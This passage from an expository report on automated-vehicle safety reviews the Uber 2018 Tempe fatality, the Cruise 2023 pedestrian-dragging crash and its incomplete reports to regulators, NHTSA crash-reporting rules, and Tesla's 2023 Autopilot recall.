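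The case for the standards begins with how those weeks are spent. Nouri, Berger and Törner concluded that their nine difficulties all involved intellectual work, in which people think through what a change might do. Automation can and should take over the search for outdated documents, but the thinking is harder to do without. The later review describes an aircraft manufacturer that put speed ahead of its safety process when it modified an existing model, which led to fatal crashes and a worldwide grounding. ISO 26262 also requires a manufacturer to check, before it releases a changed component, that the unchanged parts still work. That duty applies no matter how the software was written, and a team that took it seriously would have caught a new version that had become worse at recognising wheelchairs.

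The two cases partly concern different changes. A carmaker that raises its system's top speed or sends it onto a new kind of road creates new hazards, so a few weeks of analysis seem reasonable. The companies' impatience is justified when a retrained network does the same job on the same roads, because it usually needs a good set of regression tests and a safety case that someone can update in days, not a new hazard analysis.

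The most important question about a learned component is how often it may be wrong. The standards leave the answer to the manufacturer, so they hardly slow anyone down on this point. SOTIF requires an acceptance criterion but doesn't set its value, UL 4600 requires a safety argument but has no pass mark, and ISO/PAS 8800 starts from an error rate that is supposed to have been worked out elsewhere.

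## Uber, 2018: a fatal test drive without a safety management system

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first person killed in a crash with an automated test vehicle. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed.

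The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes and recommends changes but cannot enforce them, spent 20 months on the case. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), covers both the software's decisions and how the company operated.

### The last six seconds

ATG's software combined data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). It tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

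| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and driving along the next lane |
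| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, too late to steer around; a one-second delay on braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ends; an alert sounds and the car plans to slow gently |

Vasquez took the wheel two hundredths of a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

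The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle's goal, for example, was to follow its lane. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new, with no known speed. Objects classed as unknown had no goal, so the software assumed they would stay where they were.

At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, a person crosses a lane of that road in about three seconds. Herzberg entered the lane next to the car's 3.9 seconds before impact. A program that had kept her earlier positions could have calculated that she was crossing the road and would soon be in front of the car. ATG's program repeatedly discarded those positions and started again, and between restarts it predicted that she would travel along the road like a car or a cyclist.

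### Why the choices looked reasonable

A self-driving car that brakes hard for a shadow may be hit from behind. ATG had recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving its cars in self-driving mode since September 2016, and in 25 of them another vehicle had rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless braking, but the figure helps explain why engineers would want to avoid such braking.

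The prediction rules probably reduced false alarms, although ATG's reasons for them are not on record. When an object's label changes, the sensors may have detected a different object, and adding its position to the old track could produce an implausible speed. Most things that software cannot identify, such as bushes, stay still. Most people standing beside a road away from a crosswalk do not step into traffic, and the software did not assign such people the goal of crossing. It could still predict a crossing from a person's movements, but only if it had consistently classified that person as a pedestrian.

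ATG said it used the one-second delay, which it called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The delay applied in emergencies, when avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second squared each second. During the delay the software checked the hazard again, and the operator had a chance to take over. According to the NTSB's final report, there was no alert at the start of that second, although IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes one. After the delay, the car braked if it could still prevent the crash without exceeding the braking limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, because ATG had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

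The delay probably mattered less than the prediction errors, though it is the most startling of these choices. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, as hard as ATG's limits allowed, it would have lost an extra ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second, or about 8 mph, and hit Herzberg at roughly 31 mph instead of 39. The software had already tracked her for more than four seconds without predicting that she would cross.

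The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which ATG switched off whenever its software was driving. ATG did this to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", according to the preliminary findings that Fortune (2018) reported. The final report gives two technical reasons. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and there was no rule for which command the brakes should follow when the systems conflicted.

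Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result, and its simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, re-enacted the crash with a dummy and a standard XC90, and the car either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

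Each choice was defensible if another safeguard would catch the mistakes it allowed. The prediction rules relied on emergency braking, ATG's emergency braking relied on the operator, and the Volvo's own emergency braking was off. ATG was therefore relying on what ISO 26262 calls controllability, and a single operator had to provide all of it.

### The operator and her employer

While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. Streaming records showed that a television programme had been playing on her account throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time.

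Investigators call this kind of lapse automation complacency, meaning that people watch a machine less carefully when it rarely fails. Vasquez had completed the same route in self-driving mode 73 times.

ATG banned phones and pointed cameras at its operators. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them breaking the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. But managers seldom looked at the recordings unless someone had reported a colleague, and they kept no count of their checks. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez before the crash. On her previous lap that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road.

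Until autumn 2017, ATG had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events on a laptop. It then installed a tablet to make note-taking easier and assigned both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, used two people per car. A second person might have seen Herzberg, and would at least have made the operator less comfortable watching television.

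ATG employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager who worked only on safety. The head of operations also oversaw safety, but had no experience in safety management. The NTSB compared ATG's practices with a safety management system, the approach used in aviation. Under such a system, a company sets safety policies, looks for risks, checks that its precautions work, and trains its staff. The NTSB found weaknesses at ATG in all four areas.

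### Who was to blame

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the driving environment and the automated system because she was "visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It listed three contributing factors at ATG: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency. The board called these "all a consequence of" ATG's "inadequate safety culture". The other two contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona Department of Transportation's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing".

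Visual Expert, a website on human factors, called it surprising that the NTSB listed the operator first among the causes after accepting so much evidence that people are bad at monitoring automation. The order matters to the public, even though the NTSB's job is to prevent crashes rather than assign legal blame.

Arizona did not require developers to apply for permission to test with a person in the car, so Uber had not submitted a safety plan for the state to review. NHTSA did not require one either. It did not order companies to report crashes until three years later, and its safety self-assessments were voluntary. By the time of the NTSB's final report, 16 developers had submitted an assessment, while 62 held testing permits in California alone. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the assessments compulsory and evaluate them. They were still voluntary when Nouri and colleagues examined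 them for their 2025 review.

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers disputed the account of her phone use, saying that she had been looking at Uber's messaging program on a work phone while the television programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. They also argued that Uber shared the blame because it had left her alone in the car. The prosecutor replied that her only job was to watch the road.

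### What Uber changed

ATG stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and accounted for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. ATG removed the one-second delay, let the car brake to soften an unavoidable crash, and allowed braking to increase faster, raising the limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. It also moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking command should take priority, so the Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

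ATG simulated the crash again with software from September 2018. The simulated car recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact, which prevented the crash. ATG also reported that false alarms did not increase after it removed the delay, but it had tested the change on the road only at speeds up to 25 mph, where a false alarm does less harm than at 45 mph.

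The company went back to two people per car, limited driving to four hours a shift, and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. It set up a safety department separate from the development teams and hired an aviation safety specialist to lead operational safety. Any employee could now ask for testing to stop. ATG expected to take four to five years to complete its safety management system.

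In July 2019, nine months before UL 4600 came out, Uber published a safety case framework. According to Quartz, the framework's top claim is that Uber's self-driving vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Kenner (2019), in *Consensus Safety Measurement Methodologies for ADS-equipped Vehicles Workshop*, had listed the five principles behind it: the vehicle should be proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy.

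The safety engineer Martyn Thomas objected in a mailing list post, *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"* (Thomas, 2019), that Uber had published goals without saying how safe is safe enough or what evidence would prove it. Replying in the same thread, Hunter (2019) thought it good that Uber had made a first outline public, but warned that wireless updates meant to close security holes could endanger the car's operation. Both had a point, since publishing an outline lets others criticize it but does not show that any particular car is safe.

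Uber sold ATG in December 2020, before finishing its reforms. The buyer was Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, in which Uber also invested $400 million. The deal gave Uber a 26 percent stake in Aurora, according to Chapman and Hull (2020) in *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora*. Aurora (2020), which had an interest in praising the unit it was buying, announced that ATG had "built a strong safety culture". Uber's head of safety, Nat Beuse, later held the same post at Aurora, and Beuse and Lieu (2023), in *Assurance Through Safety Cases*, based Aurora's safety case on the same five principles. Uber now plans to own thousands of robotaxis again but leaves the driving software to other companies (Mathews, 2026, *Uber will operate its own robotaxis again*).

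### Did culture cause the crash?

The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", as quoted in ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*. Several findings support him. Managers knew that operators used phones, yet they removed the second operator and rarely checked the cameras. Uber gave a radar conflict as a reason for switching off Volvo's braking, but the conflict proved solvable within nine months.

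Other findings point to ordinary design error. The software discarded an object's history when its label changed, a mistake that a conscientious team could make and that driving the test route was unlikely to expose. ATG's cars had driven the 11.2-mile loop about 50,000 times, or some 900,000 kilometres. Even if the software had never changed, that distance without a death would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that fatal crashes happened less than once every 300,000 kilometres. Drivers can also stop paying attention without a careless employer. The NTSB had found inattention and overreliance on automation in two earlier crashes of privately driven cars with driver assistance.

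Some of the evidence about culture also has little to do with the crash. ATG had never tested Vasquez for drugs, despite its own policy, but the board ruled out impairment as a factor. The board's reasoning is also somewhat circular, because it inferred a poor culture from missing precautions and then blamed that culture for their absence.

The lack of safety management is easier to connect to Herzberg's death. No sensor had failed, so this was the kind of hazard that the SOTIF standard would soon cover. The hazard was also known. ATG's operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and the company trained them on a closed course with motorised dummies simulating jaywalkers. Yet its software did not include jaywalking among the goals it could assign to a pedestrian. A basic hazard analysis would have connected those two facts, but nobody at ATG had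 the full-time job of doing one.

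## Cruise, 2023: a crash report that left out the dragging

On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, an empty robotaxi belonging to General Motors' subsidiary Cruise ran over a woman whom another car had just hit. It stopped, then drove on, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries. Unlike Uber in 2018, Cruise held state permits to carry paying passengers without a driver, and NHTSA's Standing General Order required it to report the crash. Its first two reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging.

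Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what its staff had told the authorities, and Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to explain what the car had done. Both reports appear in Cruise's *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024), with parts of Exponent's report blacked out.

### Why the car drove on

The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After it turned green, the woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The Nissan's driver fled. The robotaxi sent its first braking command a quarter of a second before reaching her, hit her at 18.6 mph and ran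 over her with its left front wheel. It came to rest 1.8 seconds after the impact and set off again a twentieth of a second later.

Cruise's software had several responses to a collision, including an emergency stop after a serious one and pulling over to the outermost lane after a milder one. The choice depended partly on what the car had hit and on which side. Exponent found that the software treated anything other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so its failure to recognise the woman did not affect this choice. But it got her position wrong. It located an impact by checking where it had been tracking nearby objects just beforehand, and by then the woman was so close that the lidar sensors detected only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact and chose to pull over.

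Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision, because a car standing in traffic is a hazard. Cruise designed the manoeuvre to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, and California requires driverless cars to be able to reach one. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term is overstated, since it means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Cruise also had another reason to clear the road, because San Francisco officials had complained about its cars obstructing traffic and emergency crews.

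In this case the car was already in the outermost lane. The software did not accept the spot because its map mislabelled the edge of the lane. The car could have dragged the woman for up to 100 feet, but her body resisted its movement and made a wheel slip, and the software stopped the car in response to the mismatched wheel speeds. One of the side cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout.

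Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. This was a SOTIF hazard, like the one that killed Elaine Herzberg. Here too, the software had lost track of a person it had detected well in advance. Koopman argues that a car should not "forget" a pedestrian who has just been hit a few feet away, and that it should have needed permission from Cruise's remote staff before moving again. Those staff, contractors in Arizona, connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Waiting for them would have blocked a lane briefly. Koopman adds in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) that a safety driver in the car could also have prevented the dragging. Exponent agrees that an attentive human would not have driven on without checking.

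Exponent and Koopman disagree about the first impact. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too, because people take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and about another second to brake. But it also calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her by braking as she landed in its lane, 6.55 metres ahead. Koopman objects to the comparison with a human driver because the industry promotes its cars as having superhuman reaction times.

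The robotaxi's cameras had also recorded the Nissan hitting her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. If the robotaxi had started braking one second after the first collision, it would have had about 15 metres to stop, more than twice the distance in Exponent's calculation. But the software checked only whether the Nissan or the pedestrian would enter the robotaxi's path, not whether they would hit each other. The robotaxi had also sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be clear in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for people in crosswalks.

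### What Cruise knew and what it told the authorities

Some of Cruise's contractors had evidence of the dragging that night. One at the scene photographed a trail of blood leading to the car. At 3:45 a.m. Cruise's director of systems integrity, Matt Wood, wrote in a chat channel with 77 employees that the car appeared to have moved with the pedestrian underneath. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. crisis meeting where the dragging was discussed, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45.

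Cruise's leaders were focused on the press. Early news stories had blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan, and Cruise had been showing reporters a video that ended at the moment of impact. It had also told them that the robotaxi came to a complete stop immediately afterwards. The leaders now knew this was false but decided not to correct it, partly to avoid another round of news. Staff kept giving reporters the false statement well into the afternoon.

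Before its briefing that morning, an NHTSA official asked Cruise by email how the car had behaved "following impact" and whether its software or a remote assistant could tell that someone was trapped. At a preparatory meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", according to a colleague's notes. The team decided to play the full 45-second video and answer whatever questions came up. During the briefing, Wood's internet connection kept failing, and at least two participants recalled that he once paused the video at the impact and never resumed it. Nobody mentioned the dragging, and Cruise's staff afterwards marked the prepared answer about the second movement as "not discussed".

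They took the same approach with the other authorities, with different results.

| Authority | What happened on 3 October | When it received or saw the whole video | When Cruise acknowledged the movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | The video froze; no mention of dragging | That afternoon, by upload | In writing on 2 November |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Most Cruise staff recalled playing the full video, with glitches; the DMV said it ended at the first stop | 13 October, by upload | 16 October, in answer to questions |
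| California Public Utilities Commission | A phone call; the two sides dispute whether Cruise offered the video | 19 October | 19 October, but only the pullover |
| San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department | The video played properly, several times | 3 October | 3 October, in answer to questions |

The city officials noticed the second movement and asked about it. Two Cruise employees saw the full video for the first time at that meeting, and one said the moment the car moved again was like a "jolt of lightning". The video could show what had happened if it played and people were watching for it.

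Connection problems could not explain why the written reports left out the dragging. NHTSA required an account of events before, during and after the crash. A paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging drafted the one-day report. The reviewers asked to approve it included the deputy general counsel who had called the car's movement the biggest issue. They changed "launching" the pedestrian in front of the car to "deflecting", but added nothing about the dragging.

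For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues for any news, particularly about the woman's condition. One replied that there was no news, referring to her condition, and the paralegal told NHTSA that there were no updates. *Forbes* had reported the dragging four days earlier, after a city politician described it. Cruise disclosed the dragging in its 30-day report on 3 November, after General Motors pressed for a fuller account.

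### Poor judgement or an attempt to mislead

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It blamed "poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination" and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. No one person had taken charge of the response, different people attended each briefing, and some went in without knowing the main facts. But it found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. Its best argument was that Cruise uploaded the full video to NHTSA within hours and showed it to the city, which a company trying to hide something from the DMV would be unlikely to do.

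Other evidence in the report makes that conclusion harder to accept. One employee said that a colleague had come out of the DMV briefing relieved that officials had not noticed the dragging, and had said something like "we dodged a bullet". Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, also points out that General Motors was a client of the firm, and that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but leaves out General Motors' own.

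Federal prosecutors went further than Quinn Emanuel and in November 2024 charged Cruise with providing a false record in a federal investigation. Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors would drop the charge if Cruise met their conditions for three years. The admission concerned the written report, which Quinn Emanuel's explanation about faulty video calls did the least to explain.

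### What it cost

On 3 October Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify it, and Vogt called the crash an "edge case". The cars kept carrying passengers in San Francisco for three more weeks. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing both the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose it. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled 950 vehicles for a software update that would have kept the car still after this collision.

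Vogt resigned, Cruise dismissed nine executives, and in December it laid off 24 percent of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In a September 2024 consent order, NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for the incomplete reports and required it to file regular safety information for at least two years. Cruise first offered the Public Utilities Commission $75,000 and later settled with it for $112,500.

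These penalties and the criminal fine total about $2.1 million. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding the robotaxi business and moved the work into driver assistance for private cars. Its stated reasons were growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the crash was not the only cause. But the suspension kept Cruise's driverless cars off the road for a year while Waymo was expanding, which probably hurt Cruise far more than the fines. Nouri and colleagues cite the crash as an example of how releasing a system without enough confidence in its safety can delay or end a project.

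### The reporting order since 2021

NHTSA served the first Standing General Order on 108 companies in June 2021, requiring them to report the most serious crashes within 24 hours (Inside Global Tech, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting*, 2021). An amendment that August changed how companies filed their reports, but not which crashes they had to report (NHTSA, *Standing General Order for Level 2 ADAS/ADS Incident Reporting*). A second version followed in April 2023. The third, which took effect on 16 June 2025, relaxed the requirements considerably.

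| Event | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days |
| A pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | One day if the crash involved such a person | Five days if a vehicle struck such a person |
| Level 2 crash with a tow-away but none of the other serious outcomes | Five days | No report |
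| Lesser crash of an automated vehicle | Monthly report in every case | Monthly report only if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or the vehicle hit something or crashed alone |
| New information about a serious crash | Update on anything material | Monthly update on nine listed items, including the narrative |
| A month without crashes or updates | Report confirming this | No report |

The third version also lets one company report on behalf of others involved in the same crash. It runs for three years from April 2025. When the order was still due to expire in April 2026, Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* described a plan to make it permanent through a formal rule. In May 2026 NHTSA asked for approval to keep collecting reports under the third version, unchanged, for three more years.

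NHTSA publishes most of what companies file, reasoning that much of it is already available from police records and crash databases. A company may ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the version of the driving system, whether the car was within its operational design domain (the conditions it was designed to drive in), and the written account of how the crash unfolded. NHTSA can refuse. Tesla's crash data is missing information of this kind. The version matters especially for software that changes every few weeks, because without it nobody outside the company and NHTSA can check whether an update made crashes more common.

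The rule change also makes the public record harder to use. NHTSA keeps reports from before June 2025 in separate files with different data fields, and warns that some totals include the same crash more than once because several companies reported it. A fall in reported crashes after that date could be due only to the higher reporting thresholds.

### How much should companies have to report?

NHTSA explains its case for lighter reporting in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. The one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, though the agency often did not follow up for several days. Companies also complained that haste led to inaccurate reports. NHTSA expects the changes, along with greater experience with the process, to cut the annual workload from 31,319 hours to 19,208. Its chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said the reform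 would let manufacturers "develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process", according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025).

The saving is small for an industry of this size, at roughly $1.5 million a year across some 110 companies, based on NHTSA's average labour cost of about $126 an hour. The public loses little when companies stop filing duplicate reports and monthly notices that nothing has happened, but dropping categories of crashes is harder to justify for a saving this small. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) welcomed the order's survival, after Reuters had reported that one of President Trump's transition teams wanted to abolish it. But it objected to the new exemptions and said the amendment did too little about companies that fail to report crashes.

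Cruise's conduct gives some support to each side. Whoever wrote the one-day report did not yet know what had happened, and a few more days might have helped. But the ten-day report was no better, so the deadline was not the main problem. NHTSA also argues that it can manage without one-day reports because most companies contact it directly after a noteworthy crash. Cruise did contact NHTSA within hours, but it withheld the most important fact, the dragging.

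The omission came to light because several authorities had separate access to the evidence. NHTSA saw the dragging in the video it had demanded, and the DMV learned of it from another government agency. The public had to rely on a city politician who was willing to talk to a reporter. More reports would not have solved this problem, since a company can leave the worst part of a crash out of any report.

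## Tesla Autopilot: when a software update counts as a recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in the United States, every one it had built with any version of its Autopilot driver assistance. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), the form manufacturers use to declare a defect to NHTSA, Tesla wrote that in certain circumstances the system's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a wireless software update, so no owner had to visit a workshop.

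Uber and Cruise ran their own test cars and robotaxis, but Teslas with Autopilot belonged to private owners, whom no employer trained or monitored. Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle in front, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it at all times. Tesla designed Autosteer for controlled-access highways, which have ramps instead of junctions, but drivers could also switch it on elsewhere.

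### Why misuse is an engineering problem

Tesla says the driver operates the car and is responsible for keeping both hands on the wheel and watching the road. Safety engineers agree that drivers should do this, but they also have to plan for foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the manufacturer did not intend but could have predicted. The hazard ratings of a Level 2 system depend on such misuse. If nearly all drivers would brake when Autopilot failed to notice a stopped lorry, the analysts can rate controllability at C1. If many drivers are looking at their phones, C3 is more accurate, and the same fault is rated two ASIL levels higher.

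Long stretches without trouble make that expectation less realistic, because they encourage the automation complacency seen in the Uber crash. In *U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there have been 20 crashes* (Krisher, 2024), Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, says that once a car steers itself, the human brain has little left to do, and many drivers rely on the system too much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver has to intervene once every 1,000 miles and fails to react one time in 1,000, which makes one crash per million miles. Engineers then improve the system tenfold, so the driver has to intervene only once every 10,000 miles. But the driver has grown used to the system and now fails to react one time in 50, so the crash rate doubles to one every 500,000 miles.

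A manufacturer can try to prevent this by checking that the driver is paying attention, limiting where the system works, or both. NHTSA investigated whether Tesla had done enough of either.

### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in August 2021, after 11 incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles. In June 2022 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22002. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (NHTSA, 2024) describes a review of 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was on. For 446 of them, investigators studied video, data recorders and logs from the cars. For the other 510, they relied mainly on Tesla's reports under the Standing General Order.

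They excluded 489 crashes, for example because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was off. The remaining 467 fell into three groups.

| Type of crash | Number | What typically happened |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 211 | The car hit a vehicle, object or person in its path, and neither system nor driver reacted properly |
| Loss of grip | 145 | The car lost traction on a wet or slippery road and left its lane almost at once |
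| Accidental override | 111 | The driver's steering cancelled Autosteer but not the cruise control, and the car drifted off the road |

According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, foreseeable misuse played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes. All 13 were frontal, and 14 people died in them. Tesla also wrote of misuse but did not call it foreseeable.

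The best evidence for inattention is how long the drivers had to react. In 109 frontal crashes, investigators could work out when an attentive driver would first have seen the hazard. In 59 of them it was at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those it was at least ten. At 70 mph (113 km/h), a car covers about 156 metres in five seconds. A driver who took two seconds to react and then braked hard, at 8 metres per second squared, would stop in about 124 metres. Yet in 82 percent of the 135 crashes with usable data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. In July 2023, in Warrenton, Virginia, a Model Y at highway speed hit the side of a lorry turning across the road. The crash was fatal, and NHTSA thought an attentive driver could have avoided it.

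These drivers had satisfied Tesla's attention checks, so the investigators could not blame the crashes on people who had bypassed the safeguards. A hand on the wheel shows that a driver is present, but not that the driver has seen the lorry.

A driver who accidentally nudged the wheel hard enough switched off the automatic steering but left the cruise control running, so the car kept its speed and felt much the same. The driver could then be wrong about what the car was doing, which engineers call mode confusion. Of the 55 such crashes that investigators examined in detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the override.

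NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that would operate in many situations. When drivers tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off. The other systems tested let the driver steer and resumed lane centring on their own. The agency also objected to the name because "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control, while rivals used words such as "assist" and "team".

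Tesla responded that its customers were "far safer" with the choice of when to use Autopilot, in a statement quoted in EV inFocus' *Timetable for more affordable Tesla slips further*. It cited its crash rates for the last quarter of 2022, which were one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot in use and one per 1.4 million miles without it. But Autopilot is meant for highways, where crashes are rarer per mile whoever is driving. Tesla also learns mainly of crashes that set off an air bag or another pyrotechnic safety device, and NHTSA found that air bags deploy in only 18 percent of crashes reported to the police.

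The gaps in the data can also make Tesla look worse than it is. Most of its rivals learn of crashes from customers' claims, so they probably miss many that a connected Tesla would report automatically. NHTSA therefore based its case on how the crashes happened rather than on a comparison of crash counts, and that case is strong. It did not show that Autopilot makes driving more dangerous on average, but the law on defects did not require it to. A system can prevent more crashes than it causes and still pose an unreasonable risk that a better design would remove.

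### A recall that Tesla did not agree with

In October 2023 NHTSA began presenting its tentative conclusions to Tesla. On 5 December the company decided to issue a recall, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". It filed the report on 12 December, the last of the five working days the law allows.

Tesla often updates its cars' software, and most updates are not recalls. An update becomes a recall remedy when the manufacturer declares that the earlier software had a safety defect, regardless of what is in the code. The manufacturer must then notify owners and report every quarter how many cars it has fixed, which an ordinary update does not require. NHTSA can also open a recall query.

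NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the five parts of Tesla's remedy:

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers do not notice that Autosteer has gone off | An optional setting that starts Autopilot with one pull of the stalk; with it on, an accidental override also cancels the cruise control, so the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers can use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks when approaching traffic controls there |
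| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot starts | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the cabin camera is available |
| Warnings are easy to miss | Larger text, placed higher on the screen in the Model 3 and Model Y |

The update still let drivers use Autosteer on roads it was not designed for. Tesla could have restricted the feature to suitable roads, but it relied on warnings and penalties instead, and a warning works only if the driver responds to it.

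### Fast delivery, uncertain effect

The strongest argument for remote updates is that they reach almost every car, while a workshop repair reaches only the cars whose owners make an appointment and keep it. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 1,821,966 cars, about 90 percent of those recalled, had been remedied by the end of March 2024, less than four months after the filing. By January 2026 the total was 2,007,492, or 98.8 percent. Another Tesla software recall, for cars that might not detect an unlatched bonnet, had reached 99.3 percent by July 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026). Tesla began sending out the Autopilot update two months before the date planned for its letters to owners.

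The update reached 90% of the cars in about four months, but NHTSA and Tesla took 28 months to get from the first investigation to the recall.

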